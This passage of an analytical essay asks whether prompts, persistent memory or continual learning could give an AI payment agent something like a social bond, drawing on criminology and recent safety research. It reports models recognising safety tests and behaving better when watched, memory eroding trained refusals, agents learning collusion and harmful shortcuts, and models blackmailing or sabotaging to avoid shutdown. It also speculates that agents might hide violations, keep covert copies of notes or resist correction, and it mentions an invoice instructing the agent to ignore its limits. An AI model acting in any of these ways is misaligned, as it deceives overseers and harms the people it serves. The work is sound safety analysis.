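When the prompt is present in every case, the rate is 2 per cent. If it is missing from one case in ten, the rate rises to 4.8 per cent, and the cases without it account for 3 of those 4.8 points. Interlocks have the same weakness. Voas cites a sample of interlock users in New Mexico in which 76 per cent of those rearrested for drink-driving were in a car without the device.

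A residue would help only in the uncovered cases. If it halved the rate there to 15 per cent, the overall rate would fall from 4.8 to 3.3 per cent. With complete coverage a residue would make no difference, so the reply is correct for a firm that controls every call and checks that the prompt is always there.

One advantage of frozen weights is that the model cannot learn from past calls which payments the auditor tends to miss, the way the Canadian drivers learned from experience how to drink without failing the test. The disadvantage is that the model's risk without the prompt does not fall with time. In the Maryland control group, by contrast, fewer drivers committed a violation in the second year than in the first.

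### Where coverage breaks down

The firm controls only its own calls to the model. Other companies use the same model with other prompts, and a fault that one firm's prompt suppresses can appear in all of their systems. The developer could add a standing instruction for every customer, but it would apply only when they use the model through the developer's service. If the weights are open, anyone can copy the model and run it without a prompt. A court that orders a driver to use an interlock has only one person to supervise, but a model can be running in thousands of places that its developer doesn't know about.

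These uncovered calls are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who wants a model to help with fraud has a reason to look for a copy without restrictions, just as a driver who plans to drink has a reason to borrow a car without an interlock. The harm can therefore be greater than one would expect from the share of uncovered calls.

Even within the firm, the prompt may change. An employee may shorten it to save money, a software update may drop a paragraph, or an invoice may contain an instruction to ignore the payment limit. The firm's software can easily detect the first two problems by comparing the prompt with an approved copy before each call. The third is harder to detect because the approved text is still there and only its influence has changed. The Maryland trials suggest that such checks matter. In the first, officials enforced the rules strictly and the programme reduced violations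 by 64 per cent while it ran. In the second, they hardly enforced them and the reduction was 36 per cent. Rauch and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the weaker enforcement.

Complete coverage can also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes the ability as shared by American and Chinese models. The firm may send the same system prompt in a trial and in daily work, but the rest of the context will differ. If the model takes the trial for a test and behaves better as a result, the 2 per cent measured in the trial will understate the rate on real invoices.

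Monitoring the model as it works is a partial remedy, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The wholesale firm can check this particular rule more easily by comparing its bank records with its managers' written consents, which will reveal an unauthorised payment regardless of the model's answer.

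## Persistent memory, when the system changes and the weights do not

Persistent memory lets a deployed system learn from past calls, which a frozen model cannot do alone. If the wholesale firm's agent keeps notes, it can record on Friday that the auditor objected to a payment, or that nobody noticed it, and read the note on Monday. Its behaviour then depends on its past even though its weights have not changed.

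The argument that a context cannot be a bond relied on a frozen model carrying nothing from one occasion to the next. This is still true of the model, but it may not matter if a bond restrains the whole deployed system rather than the model alone, because the system does carry its notes forward.

### How a note reaches a later answer

After a task, the model or the surrounding software writes a note about what happened and stores it in a file or database. When a new request arrives, a search component looks for relevant notes, and the software inserts them into the context beside the system prompt. The model answers, the system observes the result, and the cycle repeats. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this kind of design to a shopping list, which helps shoppers without enlarging their memory.

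These notes are less permanent than an archive. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, list four things an agent can do with them: add, update, delete and retrieve. Many systems also summarise old notes to save space, and repeated summarising can distort the facts. Suppose the first note records that a manager approved one payment to Okafor by telephone while the approval software was down. A summary might shorten this to "managers approve Okafor's payments by telephone", and a summary of the summary to "Okafor's payments do not need written consent", without either step looking like a decision to change the rule.

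Some systems also forget on purpose. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that gives each note a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved the note, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set how fast the weight falls. The system drops or archives notes whose weight is too low. If $\eta$ is 30 days and $\kappa$ is 1, a note that nobody has needed for 30 days has a weight of 0.37, and after 90 days the weight is 0.05. Under this rule, a serious warning that never came up again would disappear before a trivial tip that the agent uses every morning.

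*Memento-Skills* gives a formula for how behaviour depends on memory. With $s$ for the unchanged system prompt and $M_t$ for the notes stored at time $t$, it becomes

$$P_t(y \mid x) = \sum_{m \in M_t} \mu(m \mid x, M_t)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, s, m)$$

Here $m$ is a single note and $\mu$ is the probability that the search component retrieves it for the request $x$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they stay the same. $P_t$ can still change because the collection of notes and the chance of retrieving each one change.

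Suppose one of the firm's notes records the auditor's objection to an unapproved payment. With this note in the context, the model pays without consent in 1 per cent of the relevant cases. With another note, which records a supplier's thanks for being paid quickly, the figure is 20 per cent. If the search retrieves the auditor's note nine times in ten and a thank-you note otherwise, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9$ per cent. After a busy month the memory contains many more thank-you notes, and the search retrieves the auditor's note only four times in ten. The rate is now $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 20 = 12.4$ per cent, although the weights and system prompt are the same.

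Improvements can also accumulate this way. The agent in *Memento-Skills* stores instructions and small programs, tracks how often each one works, and rewrites those that fail. With the language model frozen, its accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher than that of a simpler version of the same design on a test of general tasks, and 20.8 points higher on a test of expert questions. These gains in skill do not necessarily improve the agent's conduct.

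The residue of a frozen model was zero, but a system with memory can have one. If the firm deletes the system prompt and keeps the notes, the residue is

$$R_{\text{system}} = B_\theta(M_1) - B_\theta(M_0)$$

where $M_0$ is the memory at the start, $M_1$ is the memory at the end, and $B_\theta$ is again the probability of breaking the rule. The two terms use the same weights but different notes, so they can differ. If the firm restores the memory to $M_0$ as well, the residue returns to zero.

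### The model, the notebook and the person

Whether this residue could belong to a bond depends partly on what counts as the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ability missing from a bare model can appear in the system around it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking let models that had failed to coordinate play reasonably well. A restraint might likewise belong to the model and its notes together.

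Philosophers have made a similar case about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

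Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin whose body is identical to Otto's but whose notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. The men differ only in what they have written down, just as two copies of a frozen model may differ only in their notes. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best seen as an extended system of body and notebook. If they are right, saying that an agent has not changed because its weights have not changed is as doubtful as saying that Otto learns nothing when he writes in his notebook.

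They also suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. On this view, a husband who relies on his wife to remember his promises would lose part of his own memory if she left, as well as someone he cares about.

Not every memory store counts as part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. They add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. A database that an agent searches now and then meets these conditions much less well.

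In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply the conditions to AI agents. In one task, the agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, so some saved facts never reached the model. In another, a guard program checked the store before every action to prevent the agent from repeating one. The agents repeated none of 12 actions with a fast store, but 7.2 on average when the store was too slow to consult in the time allowed. How much of its past an agent uses therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as on what it has saved.

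Khan and Lipizzi accept an objection by the philosophers Adams and Aizawa that a memory store's close connection to a mind, however close, doesn't prove the store is part of that mind rather than a source of information for it. They claim only that a fast store, consulted at every step, can fill the role researchers already call working memory.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise AI characters, reports a proposal with six coherent ways to define an AI self: as the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the system with its scaffolding. It also describes an account on which an AI system stays the same system as long as it is equally trustworthy in the same contexts. By that standard, the wholesale firm's agent could become a different system during a busy month without any change to its weights.

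For the argument about bonds, it is reasonable to choose the system, because only the system keeps a record of how the firm has treated it. This answers the complaint that nothing persists, but it does not establish that the system has a stake, because Clark and Chalmers argue mainly about beliefs. Otto's notebook can supply the museum's address, but Otto has to want to see the exhibition, and a stake likewise requires somebody who minds the loss.

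### A record that people can copy, edit or delete

Even if the system is the right unit, its memory may be a poor basis for a self, because the firm can edit it. If the firm deletes the record of a violation, the agent will answer as though the violation had never happened. The firm can also add notes about ten years of honest service to an agent it installed yesterday, and the model has no memory of its own to check them against. A former offender cannot gain a ten-year marriage from an edited record, and if he forgot a real one, his wife would still remember it.

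Copying causes a different problem. The threat of losing a shared history restrains a husband partly because that history can't be copied, but an agent's notes can be. Suppose the firm runs fifty copies of the agent with the same notes, and one makes an unauthorised payment. If the firm wipes that copy, the other forty-nine still have everything it lost. A backup has much the same effect, because it makes the loss temporary.

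The firm can also keep the notes and replace the model. In the peer-influence experiment, models given identical instructions ranged from never cheating to always cheating, so a new model with the same notes could behave very differently. Any restraint the system has depends on both the notes and the weights.

Clark and Chalmers answer part of this by pointing out that somebody could tamper with Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and that mere possibility does not show that she has no beliefs. Their reply is persuasive when tampering is only a possibility, but for AI systems editing is routine maintenance, and companies may copy a system every time demand rises. An engineer could make the memory store harder to alter, for example with a log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and could allow only one running system to use it. This would make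 the memory more like a human past, but it would also preserve mistaken and malicious notes that the firm would want to remove.

### When the notes outlast the instructions

Memory can sustain an effect after an operator removes its original cause. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) used a written self-description to ask an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam then replaced it with a second description, asking the agent to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. While the second description was in place, simulated users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to save. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memory unchanged.

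A second model rated the answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a rushed software fix, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The decisive style had risen by 5 points, from 2.0 to 7.0, and after the restoration it was still 3.4 points above the start. The share that remained was

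$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

or about two thirds. Anyone who read only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

One of the simulated users had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness for this team. If the agent saved such requests, Tallam removed one cause of the change by restoring the description but left another in the notes. The agent's answers would then be a compromise between the caution in its description and the request for speed in its notes.

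The experiment also has no condition in which the agent received the same users' requests under the careful description throughout, so it cannot separate the lasting influence of the decisive description from that of the requests. Because the experiment covers only one model family and five tasks, 0.68 illustrates the mechanism rather than providing an estimate for agents in general.

A pilot study tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the AI judge with numerical measures of how far each answer was from the corresponding answer under the original description. The memory consisted of 50 ready-made technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. After Tallam restored the original description, 78 to 80 per cent of the distance in meaning remained. A measure based on spelling gave higher figures, but it is strongly affected by differences in length.

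These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because adding 50 irrelevant notes changed the answers about as much as changing the instructions did. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance in meaning was 0.153 with the decisive description alone and 0.149 with the restored description and the notes. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 0.130 and 0.145. Tallam acknowledges that almost any extra text might have the same effect as the notes.

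Tallam has designed a larger study of 2,700 answers to separate these explanations, but the May 2026 version of the paper has no results from it. One planned condition restores the description and also clears the memory. Tallam points out that this makes the input identical to the original, so the answers can differ only through random sampling. That condition can confirm that the engineers cleared everything, but it can't reveal a hidden change in the model, because frozen weights don't change. Another condition, which replaces the notes with neutral text of the same length, should better show whether their content matters.

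### How memory weakens trained caution

Tallam's agent changed in style. Shao, Ren and colleagues found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) that memory can also undo a safeguard that developers trained into the weights. Their agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight programming model. Over three rounds, it worked on real software bugs and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs.

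The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests without the memory and 54.4 per cent with it, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The weights were the same in both tests. The agent had collected its strategies while doing legitimate work, so nobody had to plant a harmful instruction. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from a longer, more technical context rather than from anything the strategies recommended.

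A second experiment shows the effect of the notes' content more clearly. Shao and colleagues wrote histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a convenient action had earned good feedback. They then gave seven models a new case in which the same action would harm somebody. In one, a medical agent had often succeeded by reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths, and it gave the same advice to a person who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, while no model took it in any case without the history.

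In a longer simulation, a customer service agent accumulated its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that a memory can build up for dozens of rounds and then change behaviour through one event, whereas a good marriage changed the Glueck men more gradually.

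Shao and colleagues told the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide independently. The programming agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, and the average rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Neither rate returned to the level seen in agents without memory.

On the extended mind view, Otto's notebook counts as part of him because he trusts it automatically, but the reminder made the agents safer by discouraging that kind of trust. A designer who wants the memory to belong to the agent in Clark and Chalmers's sense may therefore have to accept a less cautious agent.

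### Preferences that reach the wrong decision

A memory can cause trouble even when every note in it is true and harmless. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents notes about a user's personal habits and then asked them to do professional tasks. For example, a note might record that the user skims novels, and the task might be to merge a large product catalogue, where the agent has to choose between a quick and a thorough check of the data. The user's reading habits are not a reason to choose the quick check.

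The study compared agents with such notes to agents with equally detailed notes that expressed no relevant habit. This comparison can separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of extra text, which Tallam's pilot could not do. Across eight models, agents with neutral notes moved 5 to 12 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value, while agents with notes about cost-cutting, impatience and similar habits moved 38 to 83 per cent.

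Dabas and colleagues built their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from words that the notes shared with the settings. When the researchers used notes that had no words in common with the task, 85 per cent of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4. Real tools can have the same weakness, though. An automatic scan flagged about 10 per cent of 6,062 public tools as susceptible. The researchers then tested 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

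They also examined the internal calculations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and found that notes about a habit moved these calculations in the same direction as an explicit order to act that way. So a memory that a user dislikes waiting works rather like an implicit instruction to hurry.

Ordinary facts about users have a similar influence on reasoning. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 422 open-ended questions to four models, with and without a stored fact such as the user's age, occupation or disability. Human reviewers had agreed that the answers should not depend on these facts. Still, every category of fact shifted the values that every model appealed to, and did so more than meaningless extra text. Further training reduced the shift but did not remove it. The strength of a memory's effect therefore depends on the weights that process it, and a developer can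 partly train a model to disregard stored facts that should not matter.

Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of biased notes could produce nearly the full effect. This is their most interesting result for the comparison with marriage, because a husband's investment in his marriage grows with the years. If a few notes influence an agent almost as much as a whole collection does, a longer memory need not restrain it more.

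### Learning from what pays

Agents can also abandon trained behaviour because their own records show that another behaviour earns more reward. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained models to behave in a desired way and then let them act for several rounds without further training. The software added each decision and its reward to a history and placed that history in the next prompt. The later changes in behaviour therefore happened with frozen weights.

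In one experiment, models solved math problems with or without a programming tool. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. To make up for the extra 0.5-point penalty, the tool had to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem and by about 42 on an easy one. An agent that sees mostly easy problems learns from its history that the tool isn't worth using, even though it is worth using on hard ones.

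The small model Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning to encourage use of the tool. It used the tool on 57.3 per cent of hard problems at the start, but this fell to 17.2 per cent as its history of easy problems grew over five rounds. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. Without that training, the same model's accuracy fell from 54.8 to 50.3 per cent, so the trained model had lost its advantage by the end of the five rounds.

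In another experiment, eight agents running on the slightly larger Qwen3-8B each started with one unit of capital and decided every round whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents joined and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. All the agents could see one another's past choices and the results.

When four colluders were enough to succeed, training against collusion lowered the initial rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 or 35.7 per cent, depending on the method. But the rate then climbed as the agents saw collusion succeed. In one group, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. An agent that colluded successfully three times would have 1.73 units of capital, while one that always declined would still have 1.

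### Whether memory can sustain good conduct

The formula for memory applies to good behaviour as well as bad. If a record of profitable cheating can make cheating more likely, a record of honest work might make honesty more likely. The experiments offer little direct evidence of this, partly because their designers were looking for failures. They rewarded deviation, wrote misleading histories or selected the scenarios that caused the most drift.

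The closest result comes from the same collusion game. When six or eight agents had to collude for the scheme to succeed, early attempts usually failed. The agents saw the losses in their shared history, and collusion fell, often to almost nothing by the last round. Memory did help restore the conduct that training had favoured, but it did so because collusion had failed. If Han and colleagues had then lowered the number of colluders needed, the agents could have started colluding again.

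In a different game by Han and colleagues, agents bargained over a value that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Models trained to keep to their assigned side had consistently few lapses over six rounds, while lapses by untrained models increased. All the agents accumulated histories, so the difference came from the training, and memory does not always override what is in the weights.

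Khan and Lipizzi's guard program is another modest success, because an agent that checks its records before acting is less likely to pay the same invoice twice. But the check is more like a steering lock than a social bond such as marriage, because it works the same way whether the record covers a day or ten years.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent resists temptation better when it remembers a relationship or a long record of honest conduct. At the wholesale firm, researchers could have an agent work with one manager for many sessions while the manager explains the rules and sometimes defends the agent's decisions. They would then tempt the agent to make an unauthorised payment that would embarrass either this manager or a stranger. For comparison, other agents would receive equally long notes about unrelated work.

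If the agent was more reluctant to harm the familiar manager, and more so after a hundred sessions than after ten, its memory would be functioning somewhat like attachment. If a single sentence such as "you value this manager's trust" had the same effect, the years of shared work would have added nothing beyond what an operator could write in a minute. The wholesale firm should also want to know whether the agent would break a rule to please the familiar manager, since loyalty to a person can conflict with following the rules.

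Memory repairs one weakness of threats in a fixed prompt, which is that they have the same force whether or not the firm carries them out. An agent with memory can record what the firm did, so its later answers can depend on what happened. To that extent, its history with the firm is more than a description somebody supplied.

### What the system loses in a wipe

A memory can accumulate, and it can persist for as long as somebody maintains it. A bond based on investment needs both of these features, but losing the accumulated history must also matter to the party the bond restrains.

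If the firm deletes a year of notes after a violation, the agent no longer knows which suppliers send duplicate invoices or which manager is away in August, and the firm loses the benefit of that knowledge. A man whose marriage has ended remembers being married, but after a complete wipe, the agent's next call starts with no record of the year or of its loss. The agent therefore cannot learn from the punishment unless the firm leaves a note about it.

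Deleting an agent's memory may also improve its conduct. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, the models never took the harmful shortcut when they had no history. Deletion removes whatever the agent had learned from the memory, including bad lessons, so it differs from divorce, which removes a restraint according to social bond theory.

One could reply that the prospect of a loss only has to restrain the agent beforehand, whether or not anything registers the loss later. A man can stay faithful for fear of a divorce that never comes. Researchers could test for a similar effect in agents' behaviour by giving them memories that help with their work, deleting part of a memory after each violation, and leaving a note explaining why. If the effect exists, agents with useful memories should become more careful than agents with equally long but worthless ones. They should also become less careful when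 they learn that the firm keeps a backup.

Such a result would show that the system acts to protect its memory, but it would leave open whether the system minds losing it. The same uncertainty applies to the models that gave up points to avoid a described pain. In earlier results, a described threat of shutdown barely changed how often models cheated, which gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be large, but those models had no accumulated memory to lose.

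A firm might not want the experiment to succeed, because an agent that acts to protect its memory has a reason not only to follow the rules but also to conceal a violation, keep a hidden copy of its notes or resist an engineer who wants to correct them. The easier the memory is for the firm to inspect and reset, the less of a stake it can give the agent.

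## Continual learning, when experience changes the weights

A firm can easily delete an agent's notes, which leaves the frozen model that read them unchanged, but training is harder to undo. Once a developer has used a year of audited invoices to adjust the weights, the effect mixes with everything else the model has learned and is present on every call, whatever the prompt contains. The model then carries something from one occasion to the next, contrary to a premise of the argument against a bond.

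### How use can change the weights

In periodic retraining, a developer records how people use a released model, turns their reactions into rewards, trains a new version and replaces the old one. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor uses real users' reactions because users are much harder to simulate than the computer on which the model runs its commands. Daily Dose of DS reports that Cursor announced the retraining in March 2026 and that a new version can replace the old one as often as every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the retraining made the model's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

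This is continual learning in a product people already use, but it doesn't tie the model to anyone in particular, because each version learns from all users together. If the wholesale firm's agent ran on such a model, the firm's invoices would be a tiny part of the training data, and the agent would learn mostly from how strangers had treated it.

A firm could have something of its own if engineers trained a small added module and left the original weights alone. In a common design called low-rank adaptation, the software adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, $B$ and $A$, to a large grid of weights, $W$:

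$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the module contains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Developers commonly train such a module once to customise a model, rather than continually. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, as removing a file of notes would.

Weights can also change while the model works on a request or just after it. This would be closest to how a clerk learns on the job, but it remains mainly a research method. A company would have to store separate changes for each customer, or one customer's session would alter everybody's model. The company would also have no time to test a change before the model used it.

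In self-training, a model produces its own exercises or training examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights based on the results. The self-training systems that Shao and colleagues tested for safety are research models rather than commercial products.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers can make the influence of a prompt permanent through *context distillation*, which trains a model to answer without a context as it would have answered with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trace the method to papers from 2021 and 2022 and propose a newer version. At the wholesale firm, their version would work like this:

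1. Engineers make two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights stay frozen.
2. The student receives a request, such as the one to pay €8,200 today, without the system prompt, and writes an answer.
3. The teacher receives the system prompt, the request and the student's answer. At each token of that answer, the software calculates the probabilities that the teacher would have given to the possible next tokens.
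4. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many such requests, the engineers discard the teacher and deploy the student without the prompt.

In the notation used earlier, with $\theta_0$ for the teacher's weights and $\theta$ for the student's, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

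Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over answers that the student writes, and the full calculation also averages over requests. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

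Suppose the only possible next tokens are "wait" and "pay". With the prompt, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Without it, the student starts at 0.70 and 0.30, so the divergence is $0.70 \ln(0.70/0.98) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.02)$, or about 0.58. After training moves the student to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.08. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

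The older version trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) presents the two versions side by side and changes only who writes the answers. Ye and colleagues change that and also swap the order of the two distributions inside $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which pushes the student towards the answers to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. Either change could explain why their version usually does better. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same objective.

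If distillation succeeds completely, the student without the prompt behaves like the original model with it, so $B_{\theta_1}(\varnothing) = B_{\theta_0}(c)$. The residue, the change in behaviour that remains without the context, is then

$$R = B_{\theta_1}(\varnothing) - B_{\theta_0}(\varnothing) = B_{\theta_0}(c) - B_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)$$

which is the whole effect of the context. In the firm's case, the rate of unauthorised payments without the prompt would fall from 30 to 2 per cent. This would also solve the problem of coverage, because calls that lacked the prompt would be as safe as calls that included it.

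Ye and colleagues tried this with system prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying text in a safety task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 test questions.

| Model and task | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
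| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

In every row, the distilled model without the prompt did better than the original model with it, so distilling the prompt into the weights improved performance more than the prompt itself did. These tests measure skill, though, and a model that has learned to classify text in a safety task has not necessarily learned to behave safely.

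The same method can turn an agent's memory into a change in its weights. In another experiment, a model solved problems and wrote down what it had learned from each. Ye and colleagues then distilled these collected lessons into its weights. On Frozen Lake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, a small Qwen model's success rate rose from 6.3 to 26.5 per cent. It rose to 38.3 per cent when the researchers first tested many sets of lessons and chose the best. Nobody told the model whether the lessons it wrote about mathematics problems were correct. If an agent at the wholesale firm wrongly noted that Okafor's payments need no written consent, that mistake could also be trained into its weights, where an auditor could no longer find it by reading the notes.

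Each of these distillations took only 50 training steps, with 128 examples per step, so a lasting change doesn't require a long history. The history doesn't have to be true either, since distillation would preserve the effect of an invented record just as well.

### A gradual loss of caution

Self-training can make a model less safe even when the training tasks have nothing to do with safety. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. They also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on planning tasks in environments generated for this purpose. All of the models were less safe after self-training.

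To track the decline, Shao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers trended downwards throughout. They conclude that each step of self-improvement makes the model a little less cautious. In their experiment with memory, by contrast, the customer service agent became unsafe abruptly, soon after it received a high rating for one refund.

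The contrast is suggestive, but the two experiments used different models and tests, and the memory result comes from a single run. The curve through the self-training results is smoothed, which would make a sudden drop look more gradual. One of the two Qwen models was a base model, which had no post-training, so its decline is not evidence that a developer's correction wore off.

Their results for SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on increasingly difficult tasks, are closer to the case of a corrected model. Before self-training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

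Shao and colleagues describe this as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it learned earlier because training on something new changes weights that both depend on. "Catastrophic" refers to how much the network loses, and the loss can be gradual. Suppose one weight affects both refusing fraud and writing programs. Refusal works best when the weight is 1, and programming works best when it is 3. If the weight starts at 1 and each training step on programming moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 3, it will be 1.2 after one step, 2.3 after ten and 2.99 after fifty. The algorithm doesn't detect the damage because the programming tasks don't measure refusal.

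If half of the training examples were about refusing fraud, the weight would settle around 2, a compromise. Real models have billions of weights, so training can often find a setting that suits both tasks if the examples include both. The training method also matters. When Ye and colleagues distilled the Frozen Lake lessons with the older method, the model's score on an unrelated instruction-following test fell from 67.3 to 65.1 per cent. With their own method, it fell only to 67.1 per cent.

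People forget too, but learning carpentry doesn't usually make a person less honest. In a language model, the same weights support both honesty and skill, so learning a new skill can weaken a good disposition even when nothing in the training rewards losing it.

### When a trained change carries over

Continual learning can only sustain good conduct if the lessons apply outside the situations in which the model learned them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier Anthropic research had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials on average.

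The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. Training on examples generated with the best instructions reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. This method is close to context distillation, except that the model trained on selected answers instead of matching a teacher's probabilities.

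But training on situations so similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on situations like the tests.

Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better, even though the AI has no opportunity to misbehave in them. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the near-identical scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote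 each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although they looked nothing like the test.

Even when training changes the weights, its effect can depend on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the AI in it was not named Claude, as if part of its training applied only to a character with that name. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to a similar gap. Almost all of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and it did not generalize well to agents that could act. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

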